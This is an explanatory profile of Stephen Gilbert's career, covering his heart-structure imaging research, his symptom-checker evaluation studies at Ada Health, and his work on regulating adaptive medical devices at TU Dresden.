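# Stephen Gilbert: from heart research and Ada Health to medical device regulatory science at TU Dresden

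## Medical device regulation, and Gilbert's scientific training up to 2017

Stephen Gilbert, a computational biologist from Northern Ireland, has been Professor of Medical Device Regulatory Science at TU Dresden in eastern Germany since 2022. The chair belongs to the university's Else Kröner Fresenius Center for Digital Health (EKFZ). No other German medical faculty had a professorship in the field, according to TU Dresden's *Unique at a Medical Faculty in Germany* (2022). Gilbert previously worked in industry and, before that, researched the structure of the heart.

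### Medical devices in EU law

A medical device is a product whose maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. It can be a sticking plaster, an artificial heart valve or a piece of software. Drugs, which act mainly through the body's chemistry, fall under separate laws. A product's intended purpose is the use that its maker states on the label, in the instructions and in advertising. For example, a wristband that shows joggers their pulse is a fitness product, but it becomes a medical device if the maker sells it to detect an irregular heartbeat. The intended purpose also largely determines a device's risk class, which ranges from class I for a simple plaster to class III for a heart valve.

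The governing law is the EU Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), or MDR, which has applied since May 2021. Before selling a device in the EU, the maker must normally put the CE marking on it to declare that it meets EU requirements. To do so, the maker needs a file of technical evidence, including a clinical evaluation, in which it collects and assesses clinical data to show that the device is safe and performs as claimed. For most class I devices, the maker's own declaration is enough. For riskier devices, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU state, checks the evidence first. After launch, the maker must keep collecting data on the device and report serious incidents to national authorities.

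Regulatory science is research into the methods and evidence behind these checks. One problem it deals with is how to handle changes to a product. In an interview, TU Dresden's *Innovative Medizinprodukte schneller zum Patienten bringen* (2022), Gilbert pointed out that the system is designed for finished products, so any change affecting clinical performance requires a new review. Research centres in the field also develop new tests, help with official guidance and look for better ways to monitor devices after sale, according to the EKFZ for Digital Health's *Europe needs stronger regulatory science for medical AI and MedTech* (2026).

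### Leeds and Berlin

Gilbert has a master's in bioinformatics and computational biology and a PhD in computational physiology and imaging informatics, both from the University of Leeds, according to TU Dresden's *Stephen Gilbert becomes a second member of the faculty* (2026). In 2022, TU Dresden described the doctorate as one in computational biology. Neither account includes dates for the degrees, but his doctoral work ended at about the time of his Leeds thesis, *An investigation of ventricular geometry and architecture using diffusion tensor MRI* (2008).

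The university's 2022 biography describes the next stage as research in cell physiology. Gilbert was the corresponding author of a 2015 paper comparing two scanning methods, Bernus, Radjenovic and colleagues' *Comparison of diffusion tensor imaging by cardiovascular magnetic resonance and gadolinium enhanced*. The paper gives Gilbert's address as the Mathematical Cell Physiology group at the Max Delbrück Center for Molecular Medicine, a research institute in Berlin.

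The heart papers are by "Stephen H. Gilbert". The entry *npj digital medicine (Journal)* in TU Dresden's research portal gives the professor's full name as Stephen Henry Gilbert, and the library record of the Leeds thesis has the same three names. The university and the subject also match, so there is little reason to doubt that this is one person.

Gilbert worked repeatedly with a small group of people. At Leeds, he had a studentship from the UK's Medical Research Council and belonged to the Computational Biology Laboratory, along with Arun Holden and Alan Benson. Olivier Bernus was also at Leeds in 2008, when Benson, Gilbert and colleagues presented *0.1 mm cubic voxel reconstruction of transgenic hypertrophic mouse heart structure*. Bernus had moved to Bordeaux by 2015. Aleksandra Radjenovic, who by then worked in Glasgow, co-wrote both of the rat heart studies described below.

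### The dispute over how heart muscle is arranged

Heart muscle cells are roughly 50 to 150 micrometres long and 10 to 20 wide. They branch and join end to end, and in the walls of the ventricles (the heart's two pumping chambers) they form layers about four to six cells thick, separated by narrow gaps. Any point in the wall therefore has three directions at right angles to each other: along the cells, across the cells within a layer, and through the layers.

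Benson, Gilbert and colleagues explain in *Reconstruction and Quantification of Diffusion Tensor Imaging-Derived Cardiac Fibre and Sheet Structure* (2008) that an electrical signal travels fastest along the length of heart muscle cells because the junctions that pass current between cells are mainly at the cells' ends. The signal travels slowest across the layers of cells because few branches of muscle connect them. Contraction depends on the same arrangement. The cells shorten lengthwise and the layers slide over each other, which together thicken the heart wall.

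The Leeds group needed the three directions for computer simulations of disturbed heart rhythm. Such simulations solve an equation for the voltage $V$ across the cell membrane:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot(D\,\nabla V) - I_{\text{ion}}$$

Here $I_{\text{ion}}$ is the current that flows through the membrane, and $D$ is a 3 × 3 matrix that sets how readily voltage spreads in each direction. If $f$, $s$ and $n$ are unit vectors along the cells, within the layer and through the layers, then

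$$D = D_{\parallel}\,ff^{T} + D_{\perp 1}\,ss^{T} + D_{\perp 2}\,nn^{T}$$

with one coefficient of spread for each direction. A simulation is only as good as its map of $f$, $s$ and $n$. Swap $s$ and $n$ by mistake, and the simulated signal jumps the gaps between layers too easily.

Anatomists did not agree on what such a map should look like. Gilbert, Benson and colleagues (2007), in *Regional localisation of left ventricular sheet structure*, reviewed seven competing models. Two describe the paths of the cells as curves, one on nested doughnuts in the left ventricle and the other on nested pretzels (double doughnuts) in both ventricles. Another divides the wall into a superficial, a middle and a deep zone. Two more are based on the layers, one treating them as a single orderly stack and the other as two sets at roughly right angles. A sixth treats the heart like skeletal muscle, with separate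 bundles. The seventh, from Francisco Torrent-Guasp, makes both ventricles a single band of muscle coiled into two helices. This model had already influenced heart surgery, and the debate over it was heated. Gilbert and his colleagues counted at least 14 reviews, papers and letters in its favour since January 2003, and 15 against.

To explain why so many models had survived, Gilbert and his Leeds colleagues returned to principles that the physician Robert Grant had set out in 1965. Heart muscle is a network in which every cell branches towards several others, so anyone who traces a path through it has to choose which branches to follow. A dissector may follow a direction that many cells share, or may carve out a neat band that has no anatomical reality, and telling these apart requires statistics on the branching. Different models can also be right at different levels of detail. Gilbert and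 his colleagues added a point Grant had not considered: heart structure differs noticeably between individual dogs, within limits, so some of the disagreement may have come from looking at different hearts.

This does not show which models are wrong, so measurement has to settle the question. Dissection is subjective and destroys the sample. The review presented diffusion tensor imaging (DTI) as a promising alternative that covers the whole heart and gives quantitative results. DTI is a form of MRI that tracks the random movement of water in tissue. For each voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel, it produces a matrix with three perpendicular axes (its eigenvectors), ranked by how far the water moves along each. In theory, water moves most freely along the cells, less freely across them within a layer, and least freely through the layers.

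Benson and colleagues applied it to three dog hearts, using scans made by Edward Hsu's team at Duke University. The direction of the cells turned smoothly from the inner to the outer surface of the wall in every region they examined, but the angle of the layers varied widely near the base, the upper end of the heart. They concluded that a single standard map would be enough to simulate the middle and lower left ventricle, but that simulating the base would require a library of individual hearts.

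All the layer angles in that study rest on the assumption that DTI's second axis lies within the layers. In both Leeds papers, the group took this as validated by earlier work that had compared scans with tissue sections. The group also tested statistically whether the second and third axes differed in strength. All the regions passed, one of them narrowly (a score of 2.97 against a threshold of 2.94). Passing shows that the two axes are distinguishable, but not that either one follows the layers.

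### Checking the scans against the tissue

Settling that required a way to see the layers that does not depend on the movement of water. Gilbert, Benoist and colleagues (2012), in *Visualization and quantification of whole rat heart laminar structure using high-spatial resolution*, flushed four rat hearts with a fixative and a contrast agent containing gadolinium, and scanned them whole at a resolution of about 25 to 34 micrometres. They then froze and sliced the hearts, stained the slices, and lined them up with the scans. The layers appeared in both the scans and the slices, in a similar pattern in all four hearts, but were absent from much of the tissue just under the outer surface. They branched so heavily that no single layer could be followed as a separate object, which fits Grant's network better than a stack of sheets. Specialists have since accepted the layers as ordinary anatomy.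 *Cardiac diffusion-weighted and tensor imaging*, a consensus statement from a group within the Society for Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance, describes them as essential to the thickening of the heart wall.

Now that the layers were visible, researchers could test DTI directly, and Bernus and colleagues did so in the 2015 paper. They prepared eight rat hearts in much the same way and scanned each one both ways without moving it in the magnet, so the two sets of images lined up voxel for voxel.

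For DTI, the scanner applies pairs of magnetic pulses along at least six directions. The further water moves along the direction of the pulses between the first and the second, the weaker the signal becomes. Six such measurements, plus one without the pulses, are enough to calculate the matrix for a voxel 200 micrometres wide.

The other method starts from a sharp but otherwise ordinary MRI picture, which took 18 hours per heart at 50 micrometres. The contrast agent collects in the gaps and stays out of the cells, so the gaps are bright and the layers dark. Software works out how steeply the brightness changes in each direction around every point and combines these gradients into a matrix of its own, the structure tensor, which the team then averaged to the same 200-micrometre grid. Brightness changes most steeply through the layers, where dark and bright alternate, and least along the cells.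 The structure tensor's strongest axis is therefore the one through the layers, which in DTI is the weakest. (Individual cells are far too thin to show up at 50 micrometres. The method gets their direction indirectly, from the geometry of the layers.)

As a reference for the layers, the team also measured them directly in one heart. They drew the surface between dark layer and bright gap, cut it into 200-micrometre cubes and averaged the direction that the surface faced in each, leaving out cubes where layers branched or crossed. The main results for two parts of the left ventricle, its side wall and the septum that divides it from the right ventricle, were these:

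| Median angle between the two measurements | Side wall | Septum |
|---|---|---|
| Along the cells: DTI and structure tensor | 12.6° ± 5.9° | 13.3° ± 6.7° |
| Through the layers: structure tensor and direct measurement | 8.7° ± 7.8° | 7.4° ± 8.7° |
| Through the layers: DTI and direct measurement | 22.5° ± 13.8° | 54.4° ± 47.3° |

(Zero is perfect agreement and 90° the worst possible. The spread is the median absolute deviation in the first row and the interquartile range in the other two.)

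The two methods agreed well on the direction of the cells, including when the team extended the comparison to five hearts. The tilt of the cells differed by an average of 5 to 10° through most of the wall and by about 15° near the outer surface. DTI measured the layers poorly, especially in the septum. About 65% of the septal voxels had errors in a broad cluster centred near 65°, and an error above 45° suggests that DTI has mixed up its second and third axes. This is probably because the two axes are almost equally strong. In the side wall, their strengths differed by a median of 14%, compared with 78% for the corresponding pair in the structure tensor, so a little noise can reverse their order in DTI.

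The direct measurement and the structure tensor both come from the same image, so some agreement between them is expected. Their agreement mainly shows that the software recovers the layers a person can see in the image. The evidence that those layers are real comes from the stained slices of 2012.

Bernus and colleagues were most cautious about the fixative. Fixing shrinks the tissue and widens the gaps between its layers, perhaps unevenly, and the walls of these hearts were about twice as thick as those of a living rat heart in full contraction. It also makes the MRI signal fade sooner, so the two DTI pulses have to be close together, here 11.5 milliseconds apart. In that time a water molecule moves about 7 micrometres, while the layers are 80 to 120 micrometres thick, so most of the water never gets near a gap. Scans of living human hearts can leave around a second between the pulses.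 Bernus and colleagues therefore declined to extend their verdict on DTI to living hearts. They also noted that the direct measurement relied on a brightness threshold chosen by hand, and that both matrices assign a single layer direction to every voxel, even where two sets of layers meet.

Within those limits, they advised using DTI for the direction of the cells, where it is quicker and less noisy, and the structure tensor for the layers in fixed hearts. The result also casts some doubt on the layer angles in the Leeds group's 2008 dog study, though differences in species and scans make it hard to judge how much. Bernus and Gilbert also co-authored *3D MRI of explanted sheep hearts with submillimeter isotropic spatial resolution* (2021), which reports the same pair of scans on whole sheep hearts. By the time it came out, Gilbert was working in industry, having joined the regulatory department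 of the implant maker Biotronik in 2017.

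## Clinical evaluation at Biotronik and Ada Health, 2017 to 2022

Gilbert was Clinical Evaluation Manager at Biotronik until 2019. In May of that year he became Clinical Evaluation Director at Ada Health, a Berlin company whose app asks people about their symptoms and suggests what might be wrong. According to TU Dresden, he worked in these years on the regulatory and clinical side of new implants and AI-based health technology.

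The main product of such a job is the clinical evaluation report. The evaluator starts with the maker's claims about the device, collects studies of it and of similar devices, and works out which claims still lack evidence. New studies then have to provide that evidence. The report weighs the device's benefits against its risks. The data for a heart implant might show how often a part fails, while the data for a symptom assessment app have to show how often it suggests the right condition and whether it sends seriously ill people to a doctor in time.

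In *Life at Ada*, an Ada Health staff profile from about two years into the job, Gilbert says that he set up a new team to run clinical studies, which nobody had been specifically responsible for before. He says that Ada then produced studies and papers much faster and strengthened its regulatory files to meet new requirements. The profile is meant to attract job applicants and gives no figures, but the run of papers from 2020 to 2022 fits his account. Several names recur on these papers: Claire Novorol, a co-founder of Ada; Paul Wicks, a consultant to the company; Matthew Fenech, who worked on the papers about software updates; and Shubhanan Upadhyay, a general practitioner on Ada's staff.

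### How Ada's app works

The app first asks for basic facts, such as the user's age and sex and whether they smoke, are pregnant or have diabetes. The user then enters the symptom that worries them, and the app asks follow-up questions that they can answer with yes or no, or skip. It chooses these questions based on how probable and urgent the possible conditions are, according to Scheder-Bieschin, Blümke and colleagues (2022) in *Improving Emergency Department Patient-Physician Conversation Through an Artificial Intelligence Symptom-Taking Tool*.

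The probabilities come from a Bayesian network, a map of which conditions cause which symptoms and how often. The underlying rule is

$$P(C \mid \text{answers}) \propto P(C)\times P(\text{answers} \mid C)$$

where $P(C)$ is how common condition $C$ is among people like the user, and $P(\text{answers} \mid C)$ is how often people with that condition would give these answers. Meningitis, for instance, is so rare that it starts far below flu for someone with a fever and a headache. A stiff neck is much more typical of meningitis, so a "yes" to that question moves it up the list. Because meningitis is also urgent, the question is worth asking even when the answer will probably be "no".

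Fraser, Crossland and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* that the network's makers built it from published clinical studies and doctors' knowledge. It is not a machine learning system and does not learn from its users.

At the end, the user gets a report with the most likely conditions, the estimated probability of each, and advice on how urgently to seek care. According to Ada Health's *Ada Assess Instructions for Use*, the advice has eight levels, from managing the symptoms at home to calling an ambulance. If an answer suggests a heart attack or suicidal thoughts, the app interrupts the questions and tells the user to get help immediately, but the user can choose to continue. The app's stated intended purpose is to give information and guide people to the right level of care. It is not meant for final diagnosis or emergencies,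 and the instructions warn that the list of conditions may not include the one the user has.

### The 2020 comparison with general practitioners

The largest study from Gilbert's team compared Ada with seven other apps and seven GPs on 200 clinical vignettes, which are written descriptions of patients, aged between one month and 89 years. Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues published it in *BMJ Open* in 2020 as *How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions*.

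Sixty-four of these vignettes came from anonymised transcripts of calls to NHS Direct, a former British telephone advice line. A team of three doctors created the other 136. Three outside GPs then edited the vignettes and decided the correct diagnosis for each. A separate panel of three decided the correct urgency on a six-step scale from "call ambulance" to "home care".

The seven GPs took each case as a telephone consultation, with a doctor playing the patient and revealing some details only if asked. Two GPs dropped out, after 130 and 100 cases. For the apps, eight other GPs played the patient. Each typed 50 vignettes into four apps in November and December 2019, so that every vignette went into every app once. A further panel of doctors judged whether each suggested condition matched the agreed answer, without knowing which app or GP it came from.

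| | Gave any condition | Right condition in top three | Safe urgency advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 99.0% | 70.5% | 97.0% |
| Babylon | 51.5% | 32.0% | 95.1% |
| Buoy | 88.5% | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| K Health | 74.5% | 36.0% | 81.3% |
| Mediktor | 80.5% | 36.0% | 87.3% |
| Symptomate | 61.5% | 27.5% | 97.8% |
| WebMD | 93.0% | 35.5% | not comparable |
| Your.MD | 64.5% | 23.5% | 92.6% |
| GPs (average) | – | 82.1% | 97.0% |

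Every GP was more accurate than every app when only the first suggested condition counted. When the top three suggestions counted, Ada came close to the GPs and did not differ significantly from several of them. The next best app, Buoy, was 27.5 percentage points behind Ada. Ada, Babylon and Symptomate were about as good as the GPs at giving safe advice.

The apps gave no answer in some cases. Some did not accept small children or pregnant women, some did not recognise the symptom, and some did not name a condition when the symptoms were severe. Leaving a case unanswered can be proper, since a maker may limit the intended purpose to adults, but it greatly affects the score. The top-three column counts an unanswered case as wrong, which puts Babylon sixth of the eight apps. Babylon answered 103 cases, though, and was right in 64 of them. Its score on those cases is 62%, second to Ada's 71%.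 Gilbert and colleagues reported both scores and considered the stricter one more relevant to someone choosing an app, though an adult with an ordinary complaint might reasonably prefer the other.

The safety column uses the lenient method, which leaves out every case in which an app gave no advice. Symptomate's 97.8%, the highest figure for any app, therefore excludes the many cases it did not advise on. The definition of "safe" is also generous. It covers advice that is correct, too cautious, or one step too relaxed, so an app that told everybody to call an ambulance would score 100%. The paper reports excessive caution separately.

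### How far to trust the result

Ada paid for the study, and every author except Hamish Fraser of Brown University had worked for the company, consulted for it or held a stake in it. Two of the three doctors who wrote the vignettes were Ada employees, and four of the seven GPs had once worked for Ada's telephone and online doctor service.

Gilbert and his co-authors set up several safeguards against bias. Neither the doctors who entered the cases nor those who judged the matches had ever worked for Ada. The two Ada employees who wrote vignettes had no part in developing the app's medical reasoning, and Ada promised to keep the vignettes from the staff who did. Paul Taylor of University College London (UCL) reviewed the plan and a draft of the paper. In an email to MedCity News (2020), Gilbert called the design process rigorous and said that independent doctors and experts at UCL and Brown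 had reviewed the work. However, the only person from Brown whom the paper names is Fraser, who was a co-author and therefore not an independent reviewer.

The safeguards do not cover the wording of the vignettes. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that Ada's employees may unintentionally have described the patients in terms that suit an app. One way to check is to compare the made-up cases with those from NHS Direct. Ada did substantially better on the made-up cases, but so did the GPs, whose top-three score was 11.7 points higher on them. Those cases may therefore have been easier, although Mediktor did slightly worse on them by most measures. The overall pattern was the same for both sets, so the wording alone is unlikely to explain Ada's lead, though it may have added to it.

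Vignettes have a more basic limitation, whoever writes them. Real users have to notice their own symptoms and put them into words, so tests with tidy written cases may make apps look better than they are in use, as Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues warn in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022). When a team at Imperial College London had different professionals enter the same vignettes for *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance* (2022), the resulting urgency advice agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The team recommended testing on real patients instead.

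Fraser later did that with other colleagues, none of them from Ada. Forty patients at a hospital emergency department in Rhode Island had described their symptoms to Ada on a tablet while waiting for a doctor. The researchers typed the same information into WebMD and two versions of the chatbot ChatGPT, and showed it to three emergency doctors who had not met the patients. They treated the diagnosis in each patient's hospital record as correct. For urgency, they used the view shared by at least two of the three doctors as the standard.

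| | Ada | WebMD | ChatGPT 3.5 | ChatGPT 4.0 | Doctors (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right condition in top three (30 patients) | 63% | 57% | 63% | 50% | 69% |
| Unsafe urgency advice (37 patients) | 14% | 19% | 41% | 22% | – |
| Too cautious (37 patients) | 24% | 11% | 0% | 3% | – |

Ada again came close to the doctors on diagnosis, but its large lead over WebMD had shrunk to two patients. This may be partly because WebMD was given the answers that Ada had collected. Fraser and colleagues note that WebMD usually gathers less information and might do worse by itself, so the comparison tests how well the apps diagnose from the same answers, not how well they question patients. With only 30 patients, none of the differences in diagnosis was statistically significant.

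Ada's 14% rate of unsafe advice in the Rhode Island study is not directly comparable with the 3% implied by the 2020 study, because the Rhode Island study used a three-step scale and did not count advice one step too relaxed as safe. All its patients had also come to an emergency department, so it could not measure how often Ada sends people there needlessly. Ada's own researchers, including Gilbert, had studied 378 walk-in patients in urgent care. Fraser and colleagues report that the app rated 8.9% of them as less urgent than a standard hospital triage system did, and 57.1% as more urgent.

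All these scores are now out of date. The apps in the 2020 study date from 2019, the version of Ada used in Rhode Island dates from 2018, and OpenAI has long since replaced both versions of ChatGPT. Ada Health's sales page *Better care begins with accurate advice* still lists the 2020 study among its references, though it also advertises updates every two weeks. By 2026 researchers were testing dedicated health chatbots in a similar way. Science Media Center's *Chatbots als Erstkontakt bei medizinischen Fragen* cites a structured test of ChatGPT Health's urgency advice that Ramaswamy and colleagues published that year in *Nature Medicine*.

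### Ada in the waiting room

Two further studies examined whether the app could help clinics by recording patients' symptoms before the consultation. *Optimization of Patient Flow in Urgent Care Centers Using a Digital Tool* (Montazeri, Multmeier and colleagues, 2021) simulated the first four hours of the day at a small urgent care centre. In the simulation, a patient arrived every five minutes on average, saw one of two triage nurses for about 15 minutes, and then saw one of two doctors for about 20. The team ran 33 scenarios, varying the staffing and the amount of time the app saved.

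Saving 2.5 minutes per patient at triage cut the average wait for a nurse from 34 minutes to 25, and saving 5 minutes cut it to less than 16. The effect is so large because the simulated centre is overloaded. Twelve patients arrive each hour and the two nurses can handle only eight, so the queue keeps growing. Saving 5 minutes brings triage down to 10 minutes per patient, which lets the nurses handle all twelve. But the two doctors, at 20 minutes per patient, can see only six an hour, so much of the waiting moved from the nurses' queue to theirs. With the largest time savings, the average queue for the doctors grew from 5.4 patients to 8.2, even though the model assumed that the app would shorten their consultations too.

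The app's time savings were assumed. The figures for them came from a pilot at a British GP practice, interviews with five emergency clinicians, and estimates by staff in a hospital study. The first two sources were unpublished, and all six authors worked at Ada.

The hospital study was a pilot by Scheder-Bieschin, Gilbert and colleagues in a Stuttgart emergency department in August 2020. They gave a prototype to 81 patients, nearly all with less urgent complaints, and passed the patients' answers on to the staff. Three quarters of the patients endorsed it as an aid to conversation, and doctors did so in nearly as large a share of their ratings. Doctors were less keen on the tool overall, recommending it in 53% of their ratings, compared with 78% of patients. The pilot had no control group, and the researchers collected opinions about time savings but did not measure time.

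Schorr, Schmieding and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Perspectives on a Symptom Assessment App in Emergency Care*, noted that Ada had funded the pilot and that independent studies were scarce. They interviewed 18 patients who had used Ada before seeing a doctor in Berlin in 2022. Seventeen would consider using such an app again, but 13 said it had made no difference to their conversation with the doctor, and 16 said neither they nor the doctor had brought it up. The interviews suggest that handing over a report is not enough to improve a conversation, but they do not contradict the Stuttgart ratings, because the Berlin doctors were free to ignore the app's report.

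### Updates by hand

Gilbert's work on software that changes began partly as a defence of Ada. In *Evaluation of Four Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Self-Diagnosis Apps on Three Diagnoses*, Ćirković (2020) had tested Ada and three other apps on three eye conditions in 2018 and again in 2020, looking for signs that they were learning by themselves. This matters to regulators because a self-learning app may no longer behave like the version that passed the checks.

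Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues (2021), in *Periodic Manual Algorithm Updates and Generalizability*, replied that such a test cannot settle the question, because an app's answers may change over two years either through self-learning or because the company's staff edited it and released a new version. They wrote that Ada's doctors revised its medical knowledge by hand and that each release stayed fixed until the next. In the company's internal tests, top-three accuracy improved by 4.8% between 2018 and 2020. They also objected that three cases, all written, entered and marked by one doctor, were too few to generalise from.

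Ćirković conceded the point about method in an *Author's Reply* (2021), but answered that doctors and authorities cannot take a company's word for how its software works, so either companies must disclose their algorithms or somebody has to develop better tests.

### Algorithm change protocols

A few months later, Gilbert returned to the subject with a proposal for regulating software that learns. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* (Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues, 2021) discusses devices that their makers retrain on new patient data after launch. Each major update requires a review that generally takes many months, which is inconvenient for a device updated once a year and makes daily updates nearly impossible.

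They backed an approach the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed in 2019 and developed in an action plan in January 2021. Before launch, the maker and the regulator agree on a plan with two parts. The *prespecification* lists the allowed changes, and the *algorithm change protocol* explains step by step how the maker will carry out each change and check that the device is still safe and effective. Updates within the plan need no new approval, while any others go through the normal review. The maker must also monitor the device's performance in real use.

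As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company sells software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays of adults. Its plan allows retraining on new X-rays of adults, but not adding diseases or age groups. The protocol requires a test on 1,000 X-rays that the company never uses for training, 200 with pneumonia and 800 without. The software must find at least 90% of the pneumonia cases and correctly clear at least 85% of the others.

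- Update A finds 186 of the 200 cases (93%) and clears 696 of the 800 healthy patients (87%). The company may release it and then monitor the results in hospitals.
- Update B finds 190 cases (95%) but clears only 656 healthy patients (82%). It catches more pneumonia, but it fails the protocol because of the extra false alarms.
- Update C passes both tests, but the company now wants to sell it for children as well. This is outside the plan, so the regulator has to review it.

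Ada's instructions for use describe a similar requirement for updates the company makes manually. Each new version must stay within set limits for accuracy, overly relaxed advice and overly cautious advice, with more than 95% statistical confidence.

Gilbert and his co-authors call the FDA's approach a small shift, since the regulator still decides what is acceptable but does so earlier. An obvious worry is that an update could pass every agreed test and still do harm that nobody thought to test for. Their answer is monitoring, and they consider the approach safe only if the regulator is sufficiently involved in overseeing the data from real use. They also argue that the existing system is no guarantee of safety. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that turned out to be poor at spotting it. That model did not adapt at all, and in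 their view regular monitoring and updates would have made it much safer. (Four of the seven institutions listed on the paper are companies, which would benefit from faster updates.)

Gilbert and colleagues mainly criticised Europe. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 included the same idea in outline. Changes that the maker had determined in advance and the first assessment had covered would not count as substantial modifications. But the draft did not explain what a protocol should contain or how anyone would check it. Gilbert and colleagues feared that makers would avoid the EU market or that national practice would diverge, and they asked for a detailed action plan and a public consultation. The FDA issued guidance on its version in August 2025, according to *AEGIS* (2026), but *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (2026) still finds no explicit provision in EU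 device law for algorithms that keep learning after launch.

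## The Dresden professorship and research group, from 2022

On 1 March 2022, TU Dresden announced that Gilbert would start that month in a new chair, the Else Kröner Professorship for Medical Device Regulatory Science. In a January 2026 notice, the university said he had started in February 2022.

The university claimed to be first only among German medical faculties. Esther Troost, the dean, said that Germany already had a few academic structures in the field. A European Society of Cardiology speaker biography, *Professor Stephen Gilbert*, goes further and describes him as Europe's first full professor of medical device regulatory science "for AI and Digital Health". Those last words narrow the claim considerably, since a professor who works on regulating implants would not disprove it. The biography gives no evidence for the claim, and the university did not make it in 2022.

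### The centre and the case for the chair

The Else Kröner-Fresenius Foundation, Germany's largest foundation for medicine, funds the chair. It had already committed 40 million euros over ten years to the EKFZ, which dates from September 2019 and works on digital technologies that patients come into direct contact with. The centre also aims to give young doctors a thorough technical education and engineers a better idea of what doctors and patients need. Before Gilbert arrived, it already had a Regulatory Affairs Office, whose staff help project teams turn their ideas into marketable medical products, and his chair added research on the regulations themselves.

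Troost presented the appointment as pioneering work for German university medicine. According to the Else Kröner-Fresenius-Foundation's *Getting medical devices into patient care faster*, Michael Madeja, who chairs the foundation's board, hoped that regulation would take more account of research findings, which would benefit both patient safety and innovation. Gilbert wanted devices to reach patients sooner and regulation to respond faster to new technology, without any loss of safety. The university added that devices were taking longer to get from idea to approval. None of them quantified the harm that delays cause patients or the harm that existing checks prevent.

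In a university newspaper interview published on 29 March, Gilbert said that European universities often lag behind American ones in turning research into products, partly because EU regulation is stricter. Part of his job would therefore be to advise inventors in the university's network, above all on clinical evidence. He considered it crucial to plan that evidence early. For example, a team that builds an app for photographing wounds and later decides to sell it for detecting infections may not have collected the data to support that use.

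For his research, he planned automated tests, and feedback loops that monitor a device in use and adjust it in real time. He called the American change protocols fascinating and groundbreaking. He said similar EU guidelines would be only a start, because somebody also has to work out how to show from everyday data that a device stays safe while its makers retrain it.

In the interview, Gilbert took for granted that adaptive devices are more advanced and benefit patients more. His group has since given more weight to the risk. In *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (2026), a paper on intensive care, Freyer, Buch and colleagues, including Gilbert, point out that regulators can check the current version of a continuously learning system but cannot guarantee how it will behave later.

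### The research group

The group is small. The caption to a team photograph that the EKFZ for Digital Health had on its website in early 2026 gives the number as six. Three researchers besides Gilbert can be placed in the group with confidence:

- Oscar Freyer, who has worked as a doctor, is a research associate, according to the German science news service idw. He was still publishing from the centre in April 2026.
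- Rebecca Mathias is a research associate and doctoral candidate with a background in electrical engineering, nanoscience and nano-biotechnology. Her conference profile, Informa's *Rebecca Mathias*, also mentions a particular interest in women's health.
- Anett Schönfelder, whom the EKFZ for Digital Health introduced as a researcher in Gilbert's team in 2026, studies how the EU organises device regulation.

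Sanddhya Jayabalan's membership in the group is less clear. TU Dresden (2025) announced a paper on AI agents that Jayabalan wrote with Freyer, Gilbert and Jakob Kather, but people outside the group often co-write its papers.

In January 2026, Gilbert took up a second membership in the Faculty of Business and Economics while keeping his chair at the EKFZ. The faculty expected common ground because his work touches on economics and policy as well as medicine and computing. By then, his main interest had moved from adaptive devices in general to AI agents and large language models that advise doctors and patients. Informa's *Stephen Gilbert*, an undated profile in his own words, lists other interests, including digital twins (computer models of individual patients) and products that combine a drug with software.

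### Four funded projects

Most public information about the group's funding concerns four joint projects. Two have ended, ASSESS DHT is due to finish in December 2026, and CYMEDSEC has almost a year left.

| Project | Dates | Funder and amount | Coordinator | Partners include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIMEDS | August 2022 – July 2025 | German research ministry, €1.46 million | TU Dresden | Siemens Healthineers, TÜV SÜD, iSAX, Germany's device authority BfArM |
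| PATH | December 2022 – December 2025 | German research ministry, €2.27 million | Gilbert | Ada Health, Una Health, movisens, the university hospitals of Dresden and Leipzig |
| CYMEDSEC | November 2023 – October 2027 | EU, about €6.1 million | TU Dresden | Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Barkhausen Institut, secunet, hospitals in Italy and Portugal |
| ASSESS DHT | January 2024 – December 2026 | EU, about €6.4 million | empirica, Bonn | University of Oxford, assessment bodies in Austria, Britain, Spain and Sweden |

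KIMEDS dealt with the paperwork of certification. A device maker has to record what could go wrong, what it has done about each risk, and how it knows those measures work. Makers usually write these records by hand in tables and text documents, which makes them slow to produce and check. The partners wanted to put the records in a form that a computer can also check, according to the EKFZ for Digital Health's *Improved certification of medical software with Artificial Intelligence* and its launch announcement.

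Much of the project's method is formal logic, although the "KI" in its name is German for AI. The partners built an ontology, a fixed vocabulary of terms and their relations, so that software can draw conclusions from what a maker enters. For example, the maker of an insulin pump might enter the risk of a double dose and a countermeasure that caps the dose, but attach no test of the cap. A program with the rule that every countermeasure needs evidence can report the gap before a human reviewer opens the file.

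By the end of the project, the partners had working prototypes of three programs, for makers, notified bodies and authorities, and formats for submitting risk data electronically, according to TÜV SÜD's *KIMEDS*. TÜV SÜD, which took part as a notified body, expects the system to reduce the work of checking. It bases this on the design and the response at workshops, and reports no measurements of time saved. The EKFZ for Digital Health noted at the launch that Biotronik, Gilbert's former employer, was an associated partner.

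CYMEDSEC, a project Gilbert coordinates, aims to protect networked medical devices, such as monitors that patients wear at home. Gilbert told TU Dresden (2023) that such monitoring had become crucial during the Covid pandemic because it let patients leave hospital early, but that it depends on keeping out hackers and ransomware. The partners are working on devices with security built in from the start and simulating attacks in digital laboratories. They also plan a free online toolbox for weighing a device's benefits against its security risks, according to the EKFZ for Digital Health. This is necessary because security measures can interfere with treatment. A strict login protects a ventilator from intruders, for instance, but may delay a nurse in an emergency.

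The project's ethical and legal work includes patients' rights. One partner is the Health and Ageing Law Lab at Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). The university receives 440,625 euros of the budget, according to VUB's *Enhanced cybersecurity for networked medical devices*. Gilbert and Paul Quinn, a professor of health law at the lab, coordinated a summer school in 2024. The VUB event page names Freyer and the Brussels doctoral researcher Ashwinee Kumar as the school's co-convenors.

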